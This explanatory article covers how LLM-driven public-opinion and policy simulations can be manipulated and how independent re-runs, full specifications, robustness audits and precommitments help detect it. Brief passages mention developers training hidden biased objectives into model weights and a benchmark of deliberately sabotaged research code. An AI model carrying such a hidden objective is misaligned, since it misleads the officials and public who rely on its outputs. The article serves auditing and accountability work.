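# Open-source auditing and independent re-running as safeguards against the manipulation of AI simulations

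## How the result of an AI simulation can be manipulated

An AI simulation is a run of an AI model, or of many software agents driven by one model, whose output someone takes as evidence of how people or another system would behave. Most current examples use large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The operator, who sets up and runs the simulation and reports its result, describes a person to the model, asks how that person would answer, and repeats this with hundreds or thousands of other descriptions. Pollsters call this method silicon sampling and its product a synthetic survey. In more elaborate versions, the simulated people also talk to one another or move through a simulated place.

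Governments have begun to use such tools. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public*, published in September 2026, describes Echo, an app in which public officers paste a draft announcement and read the reactions of AI personas built from focus-group transcripts. In a test on a sample Budget announcement of a $2 billion wage subsidy, the persona of a business owner objected to the cost, and another asked what would change once the subsidy ended. GovTech tells officers to treat these reactions as hypotheses to take to real focus groups. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes agent simulations designed with emergency-preparedness policymakers and concludes that the tools can become useful under specific conditions, although their outputs vary at random and are hard to validate. Political campaigns are less cautious. Key (2026), in *It's kind of like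 magic*, reports that the New York start-up Aaru advertises its simulations as a way to select candidates for office. These uses draw on academic work. Pereira and Xing, in *AI use needs a cautionary pause*, mention a Stanford team that simulated more than 1,000 real people from in-depth interviews and reported 85% accuracy on survey questions.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, its weights, and a program that computes with them. The program handles text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again. If token *i* has score $z_i$, its probability is

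$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that someone has to choose. A low temperature concentrates the draw on the highest-scoring tokens, and at zero, by convention, the program always takes the top one. The draws come from a generator of pseudo-random numbers, and the seed is the number that fixes its sequence. With the same seed and the same probabilities, the program makes the same draws.

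The developer of a model is the organisation that trained it. Some developers release open weights, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run. For other models, the operator sends prompts (the instructions and questions) to a provider, which runs the model on its own machines and sends back the answers. Whether or not the provider is also the developer, the operator sees the returned text and mostly relies on the provider to say truthfully what produced it.

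### One figure for a fuel tax

Suppose a finance ministry wants to know how the public would react to a higher fuel tax. It pays a contractor to simulate the responses of 1,000 artificial citizens, and the contractor reports only that 58% are in favour.

A figure like that depends on many decisions about how to build the simulation. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes one such pipeline in unusual detail. Pew, a US polling organisation, built an artificial double for each of several thousand real members of its survey panel. Each double's profile held the person's age, income, religion, voting record and other details, plus 71 answers from an earlier survey on political attitudes and a short "expert reflection" on the person written by a model. The double then took the survey one question at a time, with its earlier answers pasted back into the prompt, and Pew adjusted the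 sample statistically to match the population. The ministry in the example cannot see any of these decisions from the 58% figure.

### Where the figure can change

The first way to manipulate the result is through the wording of the prompts and personas. The contractor can ask about "a fuel tax that pays for better buses" or about "a higher price at the pump", and can give more or fewer of the 1,000 citizens a long drive to work. The operator can make these choices, as can an insider, a member of its staff who acts without its knowledge. Small design choices can change a result substantially, in conventional polling as well as in simulations. The Straits Times' *It’s called ‘silicon sampling’ and it’s going to ruin public opinion polling*, an opinion essay, recounts how Nate Cohn of the New York Times gave five pollsters the same raw election data in 2016 and got back estimates that spanned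 five points, although nobody had falsified anything.

Someone can also manipulate the result through the choice of model. Pew gave the same questionnaire to 6,700 simulated respondents twice, once with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and once with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and published the comparison in *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026). The table shows three of the questions.

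| Share of respondents | Humans | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69% | 100% | 70% |
| See clear solutions to most big issues | 56% | 57% | 25% |
| Want abortion legal in all or most cases | 60% | 48% | 62% |

The two models had similar average errors across the whole survey, 13.3 and 11.4 points, but they did well on almost entirely different questions. A contractor who tried both could therefore keep the more convenient answer on the fuel tax and honestly defend the choice of model. The provider can also change the result by serving a different or degraded model under the name of the one it promised, possibly without the contractor's knowledge. This is called model substitution. The provider may only want to save money, since quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, reduces memory use and cost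 but slightly changes the answers.

Settings such as temperature can also change the result. Suppose every artificial citizen can answer only "support" or "oppose", and for each of them the score of "support" is higher by 0.4. With the same prompt, the formula above gives about 60% support at a temperature of 1 and 69% at 0.5, while at zero all 1,000 citizens are in favour. Real personas would differ from one another, so the effect would be less regular, but anyone who reports such a share without the temperature leaves out part of what produced it. The operator normally chooses the settings, but a provider can override them or put its own instructions ahead of the operator's prompt.

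The contractor can also choose which runs to report, since each new seed gives a slightly different figure. If the 1,000 answers are independent and split nearly evenly, the share in favour has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the highest of twenty runs is typically about three points above the average. The contractor could therefore report a majority from a real run even if the average is 49%.

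A result can be manipulated after the run, when someone turns the simulated citizens' text answers into numbers. The answer "I could live with it if the buses improved" counts as support under one rule and as undecided under another. An employee of the contractor can also change 48 to 58 in a spreadsheet, which takes no knowledge of AI. Simulated answers can also be mixed with real ones. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* describes a pollster, the Public Sentiment Institute, that added 114 AI agents to an online sample of 373 real people. Without further weighting, those agents make up 23% of the total, and their answers alone could shift a yes-or-no result by as many points. Even an unaltered figure can mislead if it is mislabelled. In March 2026 the news site Axios used an Aaru simulation to report that most people trust their doctors and nurses. It added that Aaru is "an AI simulation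 research firm" only afterwards, in an editor's note reproduced in Tangermann's *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*.

Finally, a developer, or an insider with access to the training process, can manipulate the result before the simulation begins by training the model to lean a certain way on certain subjects. An operator can do something similar on a smaller scale by fine-tuning an open-weight model on selected examples. The result can then be biased even if every later step is honest, and such hidden objectives are hard to find even with access to the weights.

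People worried about manipulated simulations before language models came to dominate the field. The software company Salesforce built the AI Economist, a framework that searches for good tax or pandemic policies through reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) in a simulated economy. Before releasing the pandemic version, Salesforce commissioned a human-rights review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). Salesforce's *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist* reprints the risks that BSR noted. Policymakers might rely on the simulation directly, use it for purposes it was never meant for, or trust it too much because it looks precise. They might also adjust the open-source code's parameters until it gave the result they wanted, or apply it to another country without the right data. Salesforce responded by asking everyone who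 wanted the code for their name, affiliation, intended use and agreement to a code of conduct. It also removed interactive controls from the public demonstration and published a "simulation card" that lists data sources, assumptions and limits.

BSR's point about open code is a problem for the view that publication is the cure, because the code that lets an outsider check a simulation also lets an official tune one. The danger seems greatest where the official can keep the tuned version private. If the ministry had to publish the version it used, critics could at least find the altered parameters and try others.

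### Tampering, honest error and invalidity

Tampering is a deliberate, undisclosed departure from the stated model, inputs, settings or reporting rule. A slanted question counts as tampering if the contractor conceals it behind a neutral paraphrase in the report, but not if the contractor prints it in full, because the ministry can then read it and object. A bug that silently drops every rural citizen is an honest error, even if it moves the figure further than any fraud would have. The bug and the fraud can look the same from outside, so telling them apart takes other evidence.

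Invalidity is a separate problem, because a simulation can be honest, free of bugs and perfectly repeatable and still be wrong about people. *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 37% of American adults approved of Donald Trump's performance as president in January 2026 and 34% in April, while Pew's synthetic samples gave 46% both times. Most of the error came from Republicans and those who lean Republican. Their simulated approval was 88% in both months, while approval among real respondents fell from 72% to 69%. The two synthetic surveys copied different panel members, so this was not a strict repetition, but anyone who assumed the figure was accurate because it was stable would have been off by 9 points in January and 12 in April.

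*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation of why such errors persist. Language models tend to answer as an "average persona", staying close to the typical response and varying less than real people do. Of the 21 recent simulation studies reviewed in the paper, fewer than half explicitly assessed this variation. The paper separates design faults, such as careless prompts, which better practice can fix, from limits of the models themselves. If this is right, the ministry's 1,000 simulated citizens may disagree with one another much less than 1,000 real people would, and a second run would have the same defect.

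The ministry also cannot easily check the figure against reality. Koh, a co-founder of Aaru, told Fortune (2026) that his company had re-run an Ernst & Young survey of 3,600 people in 30 countries without any human respondents. In the original survey, 82% said that they would keep their parents' wealth manager after the parents died. The simulation gave roughly 40%, and the true rate, according to Koh, is 20% to 30%. Koh is describing a product that he sells, but if his account is accurate, a simulation that contradicts a survey may be the better guide, and a client who has only the two numbers cannot tell whether the difference reflects an insight, a fault or a fraud. In this case there was at least some record of actual behaviour to compare them with, but none exists for a tax that no one has yet paid.

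### The argument for an independent re-run

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026), a position paper for an April 2026 workshop, argues that simulations can do harm through misuse and through honest error, and that no reliable mechanism prevents either. It proposes three preconditions for simulating whole populations: policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical outputs, simulate populations without their participation, or simulate without accountability. The third is the one that bears on tampering. It requires a public record of who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated the result. It also bars the party that commissioned the work from controlling the validation, and gives the people affected a formal way to contest the outcome. The paper also calls for developers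 to publish reports on how they built and tested their simulations, and to keep those reports up to date.

Luo and colleagues use "validation" to mean more than repeating a run. It includes comparing the output with what the simulated communities report about their own lives, which re-running cannot replace. Re-running only checks whether the reported figure came from the process that the contractor described.

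Under the proposal, the contractor publishes the specification, which lists everything that determines the run: model version, prompts, code, settings, seeds and the rules for reading the output. An independent party then carries out a mirror run, a repeat meant to use the same model, inputs and settings. "Mirror run" is a convenient label for independent repetition, not an established technical term. The practice itself is old, and Wu and colleagues cite work from 1997 and 2003 on the reproducibility of social simulations. A mirror run can be a replay, which uses the recorded inputs and seed and so checks the original step by step. A replay would expose the spreadsheet edit but not the lucky seed, since the lucky run repeats as faithfully as any other. To detect the lucky seed, the checker needs a fresh run with new seeds, which shows whether the result is typical. Neither kind of run will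 reveal a slanted question in the specification, so someone also has to read the specification.

If the contractor tampered, the mirror run should produce a different result, so a contractor who expects a mirror run has a reason not to tamper. This reasoning depends on five premises.

1. The operator has specified the run fully enough for someone else to repeat it.
2. Honest repeats agree closely enough for a difference to mean something. If two honest runs of the fuel-tax simulation can come out ten points apart, a gap of ten points proves nothing against the contractor.
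3. The checker can establish which model ran. Otherwise it may compare the contractor's result with that of some other model of the same name.
4. The checker gets enough access to do the work, and may report what it finds, including to people who would rather not hear it.
5. The model that the checker copies is free of manipulation.

Which premises matter most depends on the kind of tampering. To catch the employee who typed 58 for 48, the checker needs a complete specification, repeated runs that agree, and permission to report. Catching a provider that quietly served a cheaper model depends above all on the third premise. If a developer trained a bias towards fuel taxes into the weights, the first four premises could all hold without exposing it. The contractor would be honest, the checker would be competent and free to speak, and the mirror run would return 58%.

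## What has to be published before a simulation can be repeated

Anyone who wants to repeat the contractor's fuel-tax simulation needs more than the questionnaire and the name of the model. Conventional agent-based simulations are easier to describe because a programmer writes each agent's behaviour as rules or equations (a citizen might drive 3% less when petrol costs 10% more). Since 2006 modellers have had a standard template for describing such rules, the ODD (overview, design concepts and details) protocol. A good ODD description lets a stranger rebuild the model and reproduce its results.

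An agent driven by a language model has no rules of this kind. A program assembles a text from instructions, a persona and perhaps a record of earlier events. The model continues the text, and the program converts the continuation into an answer or an action. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) propose adding five blocks to the template to cover these steps.

| Block | What the operator writes down | Example from the fuel-tax simulation |
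|---|---|---|
| A. Architecture | What an agent remembers, how it retrieves memories, what it can do, whom it can talk to | Whether citizens see one another's answers |
| B. Identity | Where the personas come from, their exact text, whether they change during the run | The sentence that gives a citizen a long drive to work |
| C. Inference | Exact model version, provider, date of access, temperature and other settings, numerical precision | The dated version of the model, and a temperature of 0.7 |
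| D. Behaviour | For each call to the model, how the program builds the prompt and interprets the reply | What counts as "support" |
| E. Validation | Number of runs, spread between them, tests of other wordings, comparison with people | Twenty runs, with the standard deviation |

Block D is the longest, with two items about the whole system and fifteen about each place where the program calls the model. For the fuel tax, it would contain the fixed instructions word for word, the format the program uses to insert a citizen's age and commute, the order of these pieces, how many earlier answers the program pastes back in, and what it cuts when the text grows too long. It would also explain how the program extracts "support" or "oppose" from the reply, what it does with a reply it cannot read, whether it queries the model again, and how often it had to.

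The last of these items can change the result, even though they look minor. Suppose that 60 of the 1,000 citizens give unreadable answers and that 500 of the other 940 are in favour. If the program drops the 60, support is 53.2%. If it counts everyone who is not clearly in favour as an opponent, support is 50%. If it asks again until it gets a readable answer, the result depends on what hesitant citizens say when pressed. All three rules are defensible, so a contractor who published every prompt but not the rule could still shift the reported support by about three percentage points.

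### How much published studies leave out

Downes and colleagues checked 28 simulation studies published between 2023 and 2026 to see whether an independent programmer could determine what the original researchers had done from the paper and its linked material. They scored each item 2 if the answer was clear, 1 if the paper named the component but left something relevant open, and 0 if the programmer would have to guess. Of 306 items on building prompts and interpreting replies, 236 (77%) scored below 2. No study fully specified its main call to the model. Where the item applied, 85% of the papers gave no rule for asking the model again after an unreadable reply, and 93% did not report how often such replies occurred.

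The 28 papers left 705 choices open, about 25 each. If each of 25 choices had only two options, a paper would be compatible with about 34 million different simulations. Most of those would probably give much the same result, but a reader cannot tell which ones would differ. Studies that drew policy conclusions described their main call less fully than studies that tried to explain a mechanism, averaging 0.72 out of 2 compared with 1.00. Downes and colleagues did not test this difference statistically, and it may partly reflect that policy simulations tend to be more complicated. They call the 77% figure indicative because one person did all the scoring, using a new rubric.

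To find out whether such gaps matter, they rebuilt a naming game that Flint Ashery and two colleagues published in *Science Advances* in 2025, with open code and better documentation than average. In this game, 24 agents meet in pairs, and each picks the letter M or Q. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they do not. After enough rounds nearly everyone uses the same letter, and the main result is the share of runs that settle on M.

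Downes and colleagues built a baseline and seven variants, each with one detail changed, and ran every version 20 times. The baseline settled on M in 35% of runs. Six variants, which changed details such as the layout of the agents' memory or how agents were paired, settled on M in 30% to 55% of runs, too close to the baseline to distinguish with 20 runs each. In the original paper, the model answers as an outside observer who predicts what a player will do. The seventh variant addressed the model as the player instead, and all 20 runs settled on M, in about five rounds instead of sixteen.

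The original paper does state the instruction, so the variant represents a careless reading and not a gap in the text. Downes and colleagues also used a different model from those in the original study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a different temperature, so their result shows how sensitive the rebuilt game is and may not hold for the original. Only a very large effect could show with 20 runs per version, because the 95% confidence interval for the baseline runs from 18% to 57%. The effect is also hard to explain from the behaviour of single agents. In separate tests, the player's point of view made Q the stronger letter by Downes and colleagues' measure, but every group settled on M.

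An independent checker who rebuilt the fuel-tax simulation from the contractor's written report, and overlooked one such instruction, could get a completely different figure and mistake it for evidence of fraud. Starting with the contractor's own program is therefore safer, but rerunning it would also repeat its mistakes, such as the bug that silently drops rural citizens. A second programmer who works only from the specification is unlikely to make the same mistake. If the two programs produce different results, both sides can print the prompts each program assembled and compare them line by line.

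### Equivalent prompts with different results

A complete specification fixes one version of a simulation, but other versions may be equally reasonable. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and varied only the layout of the agents' persona description. Both agents were described as strategic players who want to maximise their payoff. In each round, they chose to cooperate or defect. Each got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the persona was written as a bulleted list than when it was a plain paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

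A later paper by the same group, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), revises some of these figures. It reports that cooperation with GPT-5.2 fell from 98.2% to 23.0%, a difference of 75.2 points (95% confidence interval 62 to 88). DeepSeek was also affected, but it was still far steadier than the others, with a difference of at most 7.7 points between any two of the three layouts tested.

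The later paper also compares agents that play each other with agents that play fixed strategies, such as always cooperating. For GPT-5.2, the average effect of the layout was 27 points against fixed strategies and 75 when two agents played each other. Presumably an early defection provokes others, which mostly cannot happen against fixed strategies. For DeepSeek, however, the effect was smaller between two agents. A fuel-tax simulation in which the citizens talk to one another may therefore be more sensitive to layout than one in which each answers alone, but this would have to be tested for each model.

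Other choices mattered less. The format in which the program presented the game's history had little effect in most of the models, and the layout of memory made no detectable difference in the naming game.

Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers should run robustness audits, which repeat a simulation with other reasonable layouts, wordings and models to see whether the claim still holds. Audits should be more thorough for stronger claims, ranging from the least for simulations that only suggest hypotheses to the most for those that guide policy. Before the extra runs, the researchers write down the claim and how they will decide whether it holds. If the ministry claims that a majority supports the tax, and six equivalent layouts give between 46% and 61%, the claim fails even though every run was conducted honestly.

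One objection to such audits is that every empirical method is sensitive to design, including surveys of real people. Ye and colleagues agree, but reply that other fields have developed routines for dealing with this. Another objection is cost, since the number of combinations grows quickly. They propose concentrating on the choices most relevant to the claim, though this conflicts slightly with their own finding that one cannot tell which choices matter without testing them. Still, even a partial audit can show the ministry that a result depends on design choices, which a mirror run cannot. A mirror run of the Prisoner's Dilemma would have reproduced either 98% or 23%, depending on which layout the operator had picked.

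### Choosing the configuration that gives the right answer

An operator can use this sensitivity to get a particular result. Cummins (2025) warns in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* that researchers without good grounds for their choices could arrive at "essentially any result" with simulated respondents.

Cummins simulated 85 real people who had completed two psychological questionnaires, one about the belief that people get what they deserve and the other about gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans. He used 252 configurations, which differed in the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of personal information in the prompt, and whether the model answered all the questions at once. The correlation between the two measures was 0.26 among the real people, but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations, so a researcher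 could have reported a strong positive relationship, none at all, or a negative one. The most accurate configuration, which used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, gave 0.24. Changing only the temperature gave 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

Some of this spread would also occur with human samples, because 85 people is a small sample. When Cummins split the real respondents into random halves, one half predicted the other's correlation with a median error of 0.24, only slightly better than the simulations' 0.26. Randomness in the models' outputs does not seem to explain the spread, however, because the configurations with a temperature of zero covered the whole range from −0.40 to 0.78.

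Cummins also re-examined a well-known study by Argyle and colleagues (2023), which had used GPT-3 to reproduce the pattern of associations between answers in an American election survey. In the original study, the simulated and human patterns had a correlation of 0.72. Cummins tried 66 configurations on 500 of the respondents, and the 53 that produced enough usable answers gave correlations between 0.23 and 0.84.

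The claim of "essentially any result" goes somewhat beyond this evidence. Every usable configuration in the re-analysis produced at least some agreement with the human pattern, and neither study measured a simple share such as the ministry's 58%. Cummins also cautions that the findings may not apply to simulations in which agents interact. Pew's comparison of two models is more relevant to simple shares, since changing only the model moved one answer by 30 points.

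Cummins recommends that researchers register in advance the simulation's purpose, the human data it has to match and the measure of that match. They should then list the plausible configurations and report the results of each. If they want to select one, they should choose it on half of the human data and test it on the other half. In his own trial, the configuration that came closest on one half of the 85 people, with an error of 0.003, was off by 0.381 on the other half. With the larger election survey, the chosen configuration held up well, at 0.88 on the first half and 0.80 on the second. The ministry has no human data on a tax that does not yet exist, so it could at best calibrate the simulation on reactions to an earlier tax and hope that the new one is similar.

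### The best of twenty runs

A contractor who leaves the configuration alone and picks among the runs is harder to catch, because the specification of the chosen run contains nothing to object to. Suppose that the simulated citizens discuss the tax before they answer. Their answers are then no longer independent, and the results vary more than the 1.6 points of the simple survey. Say that honest runs average 50% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the contractor makes 20 runs and reports the highest. If the results follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected highest of *n* runs is

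$$\mu + \sigma c_n, \qquad c_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. For 20 runs $c_n$ is about 1.87, so the contractor can expect to report 50 + 3 × 1.87, or 55.6%.

The contractor then publishes everything about that run, including its seed. If the hardware adds no numerical noise, a replay returns exactly 55.6%, and the result looks confirmed.

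A more suspicious checker makes 20 fresh runs, which average about 50%. The difference between one honest run and the average of 20 others has a standard deviation of $3\sqrt{1+1/20}$, or 3.07 points, so the reported figure is only about 1.8 standard deviations above the average. About 3% of honest contractors who ran the simulation once would get a figure at least that high, and a checker who treated such a figure as proof of manipulation would wrongly accuse them. More runs would hardly help. They would make the average more precise, but the single reported run would still have a standard deviation of 3 points, so the gap could not grow beyond 1.87 standard deviations.

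A larger exaggeration is easier to detect. A figure of 58% is 2.7 standard deviations above the average, and the contractor would need about 260 runs, on average, to reach it by luck. Tested against twenty fresh runs, it would be 2.6 standard deviations out. But a contractor who only has to show a majority needs far fewer runs.

The fresh runs are useful to the ministry even if they don't prove that anyone manipulated the result. Their average has a standard error of about 0.7 points, which makes it a much better estimate of what the simulation predicts than any single run. The ministry can use that average without settling how the contractor got its figure.

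To prevent selective reporting, the contractor has to fix the number of runs, the seeds and the rule for combining the results before it starts. For example, it might promise to report the average of all 20 runs. It can make the promise binding by recording these choices in a file and publishing a commitment, a short code (hash) computed from the file that doesn't reveal its contents. After the runs, the contractor publishes the file, and anyone can recompute the code to check that the file hasn't changed. A checker can then replay all 20 runs or a random few.

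A contractor that picks its own seeds can still cheat by trying thousands in private and committing to the 20 that give the most favorable results. Somebody else should therefore supply the seeds, for example from the numbers of a public lottery, after the contractor has committed to the model, the prompts and everything else. This stops the contractor from selecting seeds, but not from testing fifty versions of the question in private before it commits to one. The only protection against that is for someone to read the question and try other versions.

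### Open code, open weights and open data

People use "open source" loosely for several kinds of publication, and each helps a checker in a different way. With open code, the operator publishes the program that builds the prompts, calls the model and counts the answers, so a reader can see the questions and the counting rule. But if the program sends its prompts to a commercial provider, nobody can repeat the run unless the provider still serves the same model.

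Open weights remove that dependence, but an honest simulation and a slanted one can run on the same weights, and no one can tell from the weights what the contractor asked.

Open data would include the personas, any survey answers behind them, and all of the model's replies. With the replies, anyone could recount the 58% without running a model and catch the employee who typed 58 for 48, but the recount would not show that the replies are genuine. Privacy limits how much an operator can publish when the personas are based on real people, as Pew's and GovTech's are.

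Cummins published the data and code for his first study, so a reader can inspect every prompt, but whether a checker can repeat a configuration depends on the model it used. Some configurations used Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, and a checker could in principle repeat those for as long as the files survive. Most used OpenAI models, and a checker can repeat those only while OpenAI offers the same versions.

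### What readers find in published code

Open code helps only if somebody reads it and notices what is wrong. Auditing Sabotage Bench tests how often reviewers of machine-learning research do so. It contains nine research codebases, each with an honest version that reproduces a known finding and one or two altered versions that change it. Reviewers receive a paper with its code and are told there is an even chance that the code has been altered. They then estimate the probability that it has been and rank five possible corrections.

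AUROC, the measure for the first task, is the probability that a randomly chosen altered codebase is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The table shows results for the best of three AI models and for a group of people. The models and the people could all run experiments as well as read the code. The people had two hours in total, AI tools, and a report from a GPT-5.2 audit of the same code.

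| Reviewer | AUROC | Right correction ranked first | Right correction among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 42% | 53% |
| People with AI help | 0.68 | 38% | 54% |

The best reviewer located the alteration only about half the time. Gemini's five suggestions included the right one for nearly all plain errors in code or mathematics. Questionable choices in the design of an experiment were much harder to find, and for four of them every reviewer succeeded less than 20% of the time. Most reviewers were also too suspicious, because unaltered research code contains bugs and oddities too.

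False alarms matter a great deal if tampering is rare. Suppose the suspicion scores for honest and altered code follow normal curves of the same width. A reviewer with an AUROC of 0.77 who catches half of the altered cases would also flag about 15% of the honest ones. If one simulation in twenty is altered, roughly six out of seven accusations would be false. An auditor can use code review of this quality to decide where to look first, but not to conclude that a simulation was altered.

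Nine codebases are a small sample, and later models may well do better. Simulations may also be easier to review than machine-learning research, because much of what matters is in the prompts, which the ministry's own staff can read. But deciding whether a question is slanted takes judgement, and slanted questions are more like the design choices that reviewers missed than the coding errors they found.

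Even perfect reviewers can judge only the code they are given. The contractor could have run a version with a loaded question and published a clean one. If the clean version, replayed with the recorded seeds, gives the reported 58%, this hardly matters, because the published process does produce the published figure. If it gives 51%, the contractor can offer several innocent explanations, for example that the provider may have updated the model or that a software library may have changed since the run. Because libraries can change, Downes and colleagues treat any library without a fixed version number as an unspecified part of the simulation. To establish what ran, the checker needs evidence from the time of the run, such as an earlier commitment to the code, a certified build identity or a copy held in escrow.

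### The re-run of CovidSim

The same difficulty arose in a well-known check of a policy simulation that involved no language model. CovidSim is an epidemic model from a group at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson. On 16 March 2020, the group's Report 9 suggested that up to half a million people in the United Kingdom could die if the government did nothing to slow the coronavirus. According to the University of Cambridge, commentators have cited the model as one of the main reasons for the lockdown that soon followed. Yet the group did not publish the code at once. Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020) reports that software engineers called the code "horrible" and "a buggy mess".

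Stephen Eglen of the University of Cambridge re-ran the model for Codecheck, an initiative he had co-founded the year before. Under the procedure set out in the paper *CODECHECK*, the checker runs the author's code and records what happens but does not fix anything. A separate peer reviewer judges the science. The author must give the checker the code and data but need not have made them public by then. Eglen's department, DAMTP, reports that he repeated all the simulations on the faculty's high-performance computer with help from Kacper Kornet. Codecheck published the certificate for his check on 29 May 2020.

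Eglen summarised his runs with scripts that Ferguson had provided, and his summary files were identical to Ferguson's. His results differed slightly from the figures printed in Report 9, mostly by less than 5%, probably because Imperial had reworked the program since March. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* describes the program he checked as a "CovidSim reimplementation".

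The identical files show that the reworked program gives the same output whether Ferguson or Eglen runs it. The comparison with the report shows that this program also closely reproduces the March findings. Neither comparison tested the program that ran in March. The evidence is still good enough to answer the main accusation a critic might have made, that the forecast was invented or was an accident of bad code, because such a forecast would have differed from the re-run by more than a few per cent. But a 3% alteration in one of the printed tables could have gone unnoticed.

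Eglen's check did not review the epidemiology, and a repeat with the same parameters cannot show how much the forecast would change with other plausible ones. The check also came more than ten weeks after the report, when the lockdown had long been in force. A mirror run meant to protect a decision has to be finished before the decision is made, so the operator needs to have the code ready for others from the start.

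Publication made further checks possible. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provided the files needed to reproduce the report's results tables. In June 2020, a group of physicists in Edinburgh (Rice, Wynne and colleagues) posted their own study, *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*.

Eglen also checked Imperial's Report 23, which warned of a possible resurgence of the virus in the United States. This time the re-run's results were only qualitatively similar. Imperial College London's *United States COVID-19 model passes Codecheck* attributes the differences to the random element in the analysis, and Eglen judged the key findings reproducible. He could check CovidSim by seeing whether two files were the same, but for Report 23 he had to judge how large a difference chance could explain.

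## Replaying a run on a trusted copy of the model

Comparing files, as Eglen did to check CovidSim, often fails with language models even when everyone is honest, because the same model can return different text for the same request. A checker who re-runs the fuel-tax simulation with the weights and a full specification may therefore get files that don't match the originals.

### Why the same request can give different answers

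Computers keep only a limited number of significant digits and round after every addition. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, 1,000 + 4 makes 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real machines work in binary and usually keep more digits, but their sums also depend on the order. A language model performs billions of additions for each token, so a different order gives slightly different scores, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

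The order changes because providers save time by processing requests from many users together, in batches of varying size, on their graphics processors (GPUs). In a large batch, each GPU core can add up the numbers for a whole request by itself. In a small batch, some cores would stand idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial sums at the end. An artificial citizen's answer can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment. Using a different type or number of GPUs also changes how the software divides the work.

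Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues for this explanation over a more popular one, that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. The paper reports multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and getting identical bits every time. A server that receives exactly the same batch again will give the same output, but a single user cannot control the other requests in the batch.

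They also sent Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero (greedy decoding), so that chance played no part in choosing tokens. They got 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The other differences came later in the answers.

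Rounding differences are less likely to change a one-word answer than a biography, but many simulations let the model reason at length before it answers. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, small rounding differences early in a chain of reasoning can lead to a different chain and affect accuracy. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and found that the model's answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. At that rate, 25 of the 1,000 citizens would change their answers. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the reported share would typically move by only about half a percentage point. Rounding therefore has little effect on the result of a simple survey, but it makes an exact replay fail.

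### How far deterministic serving has come

Thinking Machines Lab solves this by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU. A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for a request in the same order no matter how many other requests are in the batch. With such kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. They also ran more slowly. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

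vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running language models, both offer deterministic modes based on this idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) put the overhead of SGLang's mode at about 34%. Later measurements were less flattering. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which a single request that needed determinism forced its whole batch through the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. It suggests that this cost may be why people mostly used deterministic inference for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) measured losses of up to 74%.

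More recent systems are designed to keep the fast kernels. CoRun pads batches so that they always have the same shape, and *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size and layout for the runs being compared. Detent, by Xin and colleagues, fixes the choice of kernel, which otherwise depends on the batch. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes. These figures are for settings tuned to each load, and the results match bit for bit only if the settings stay the same. The settings therefore belong in the specification, along with the software version and GPU type.

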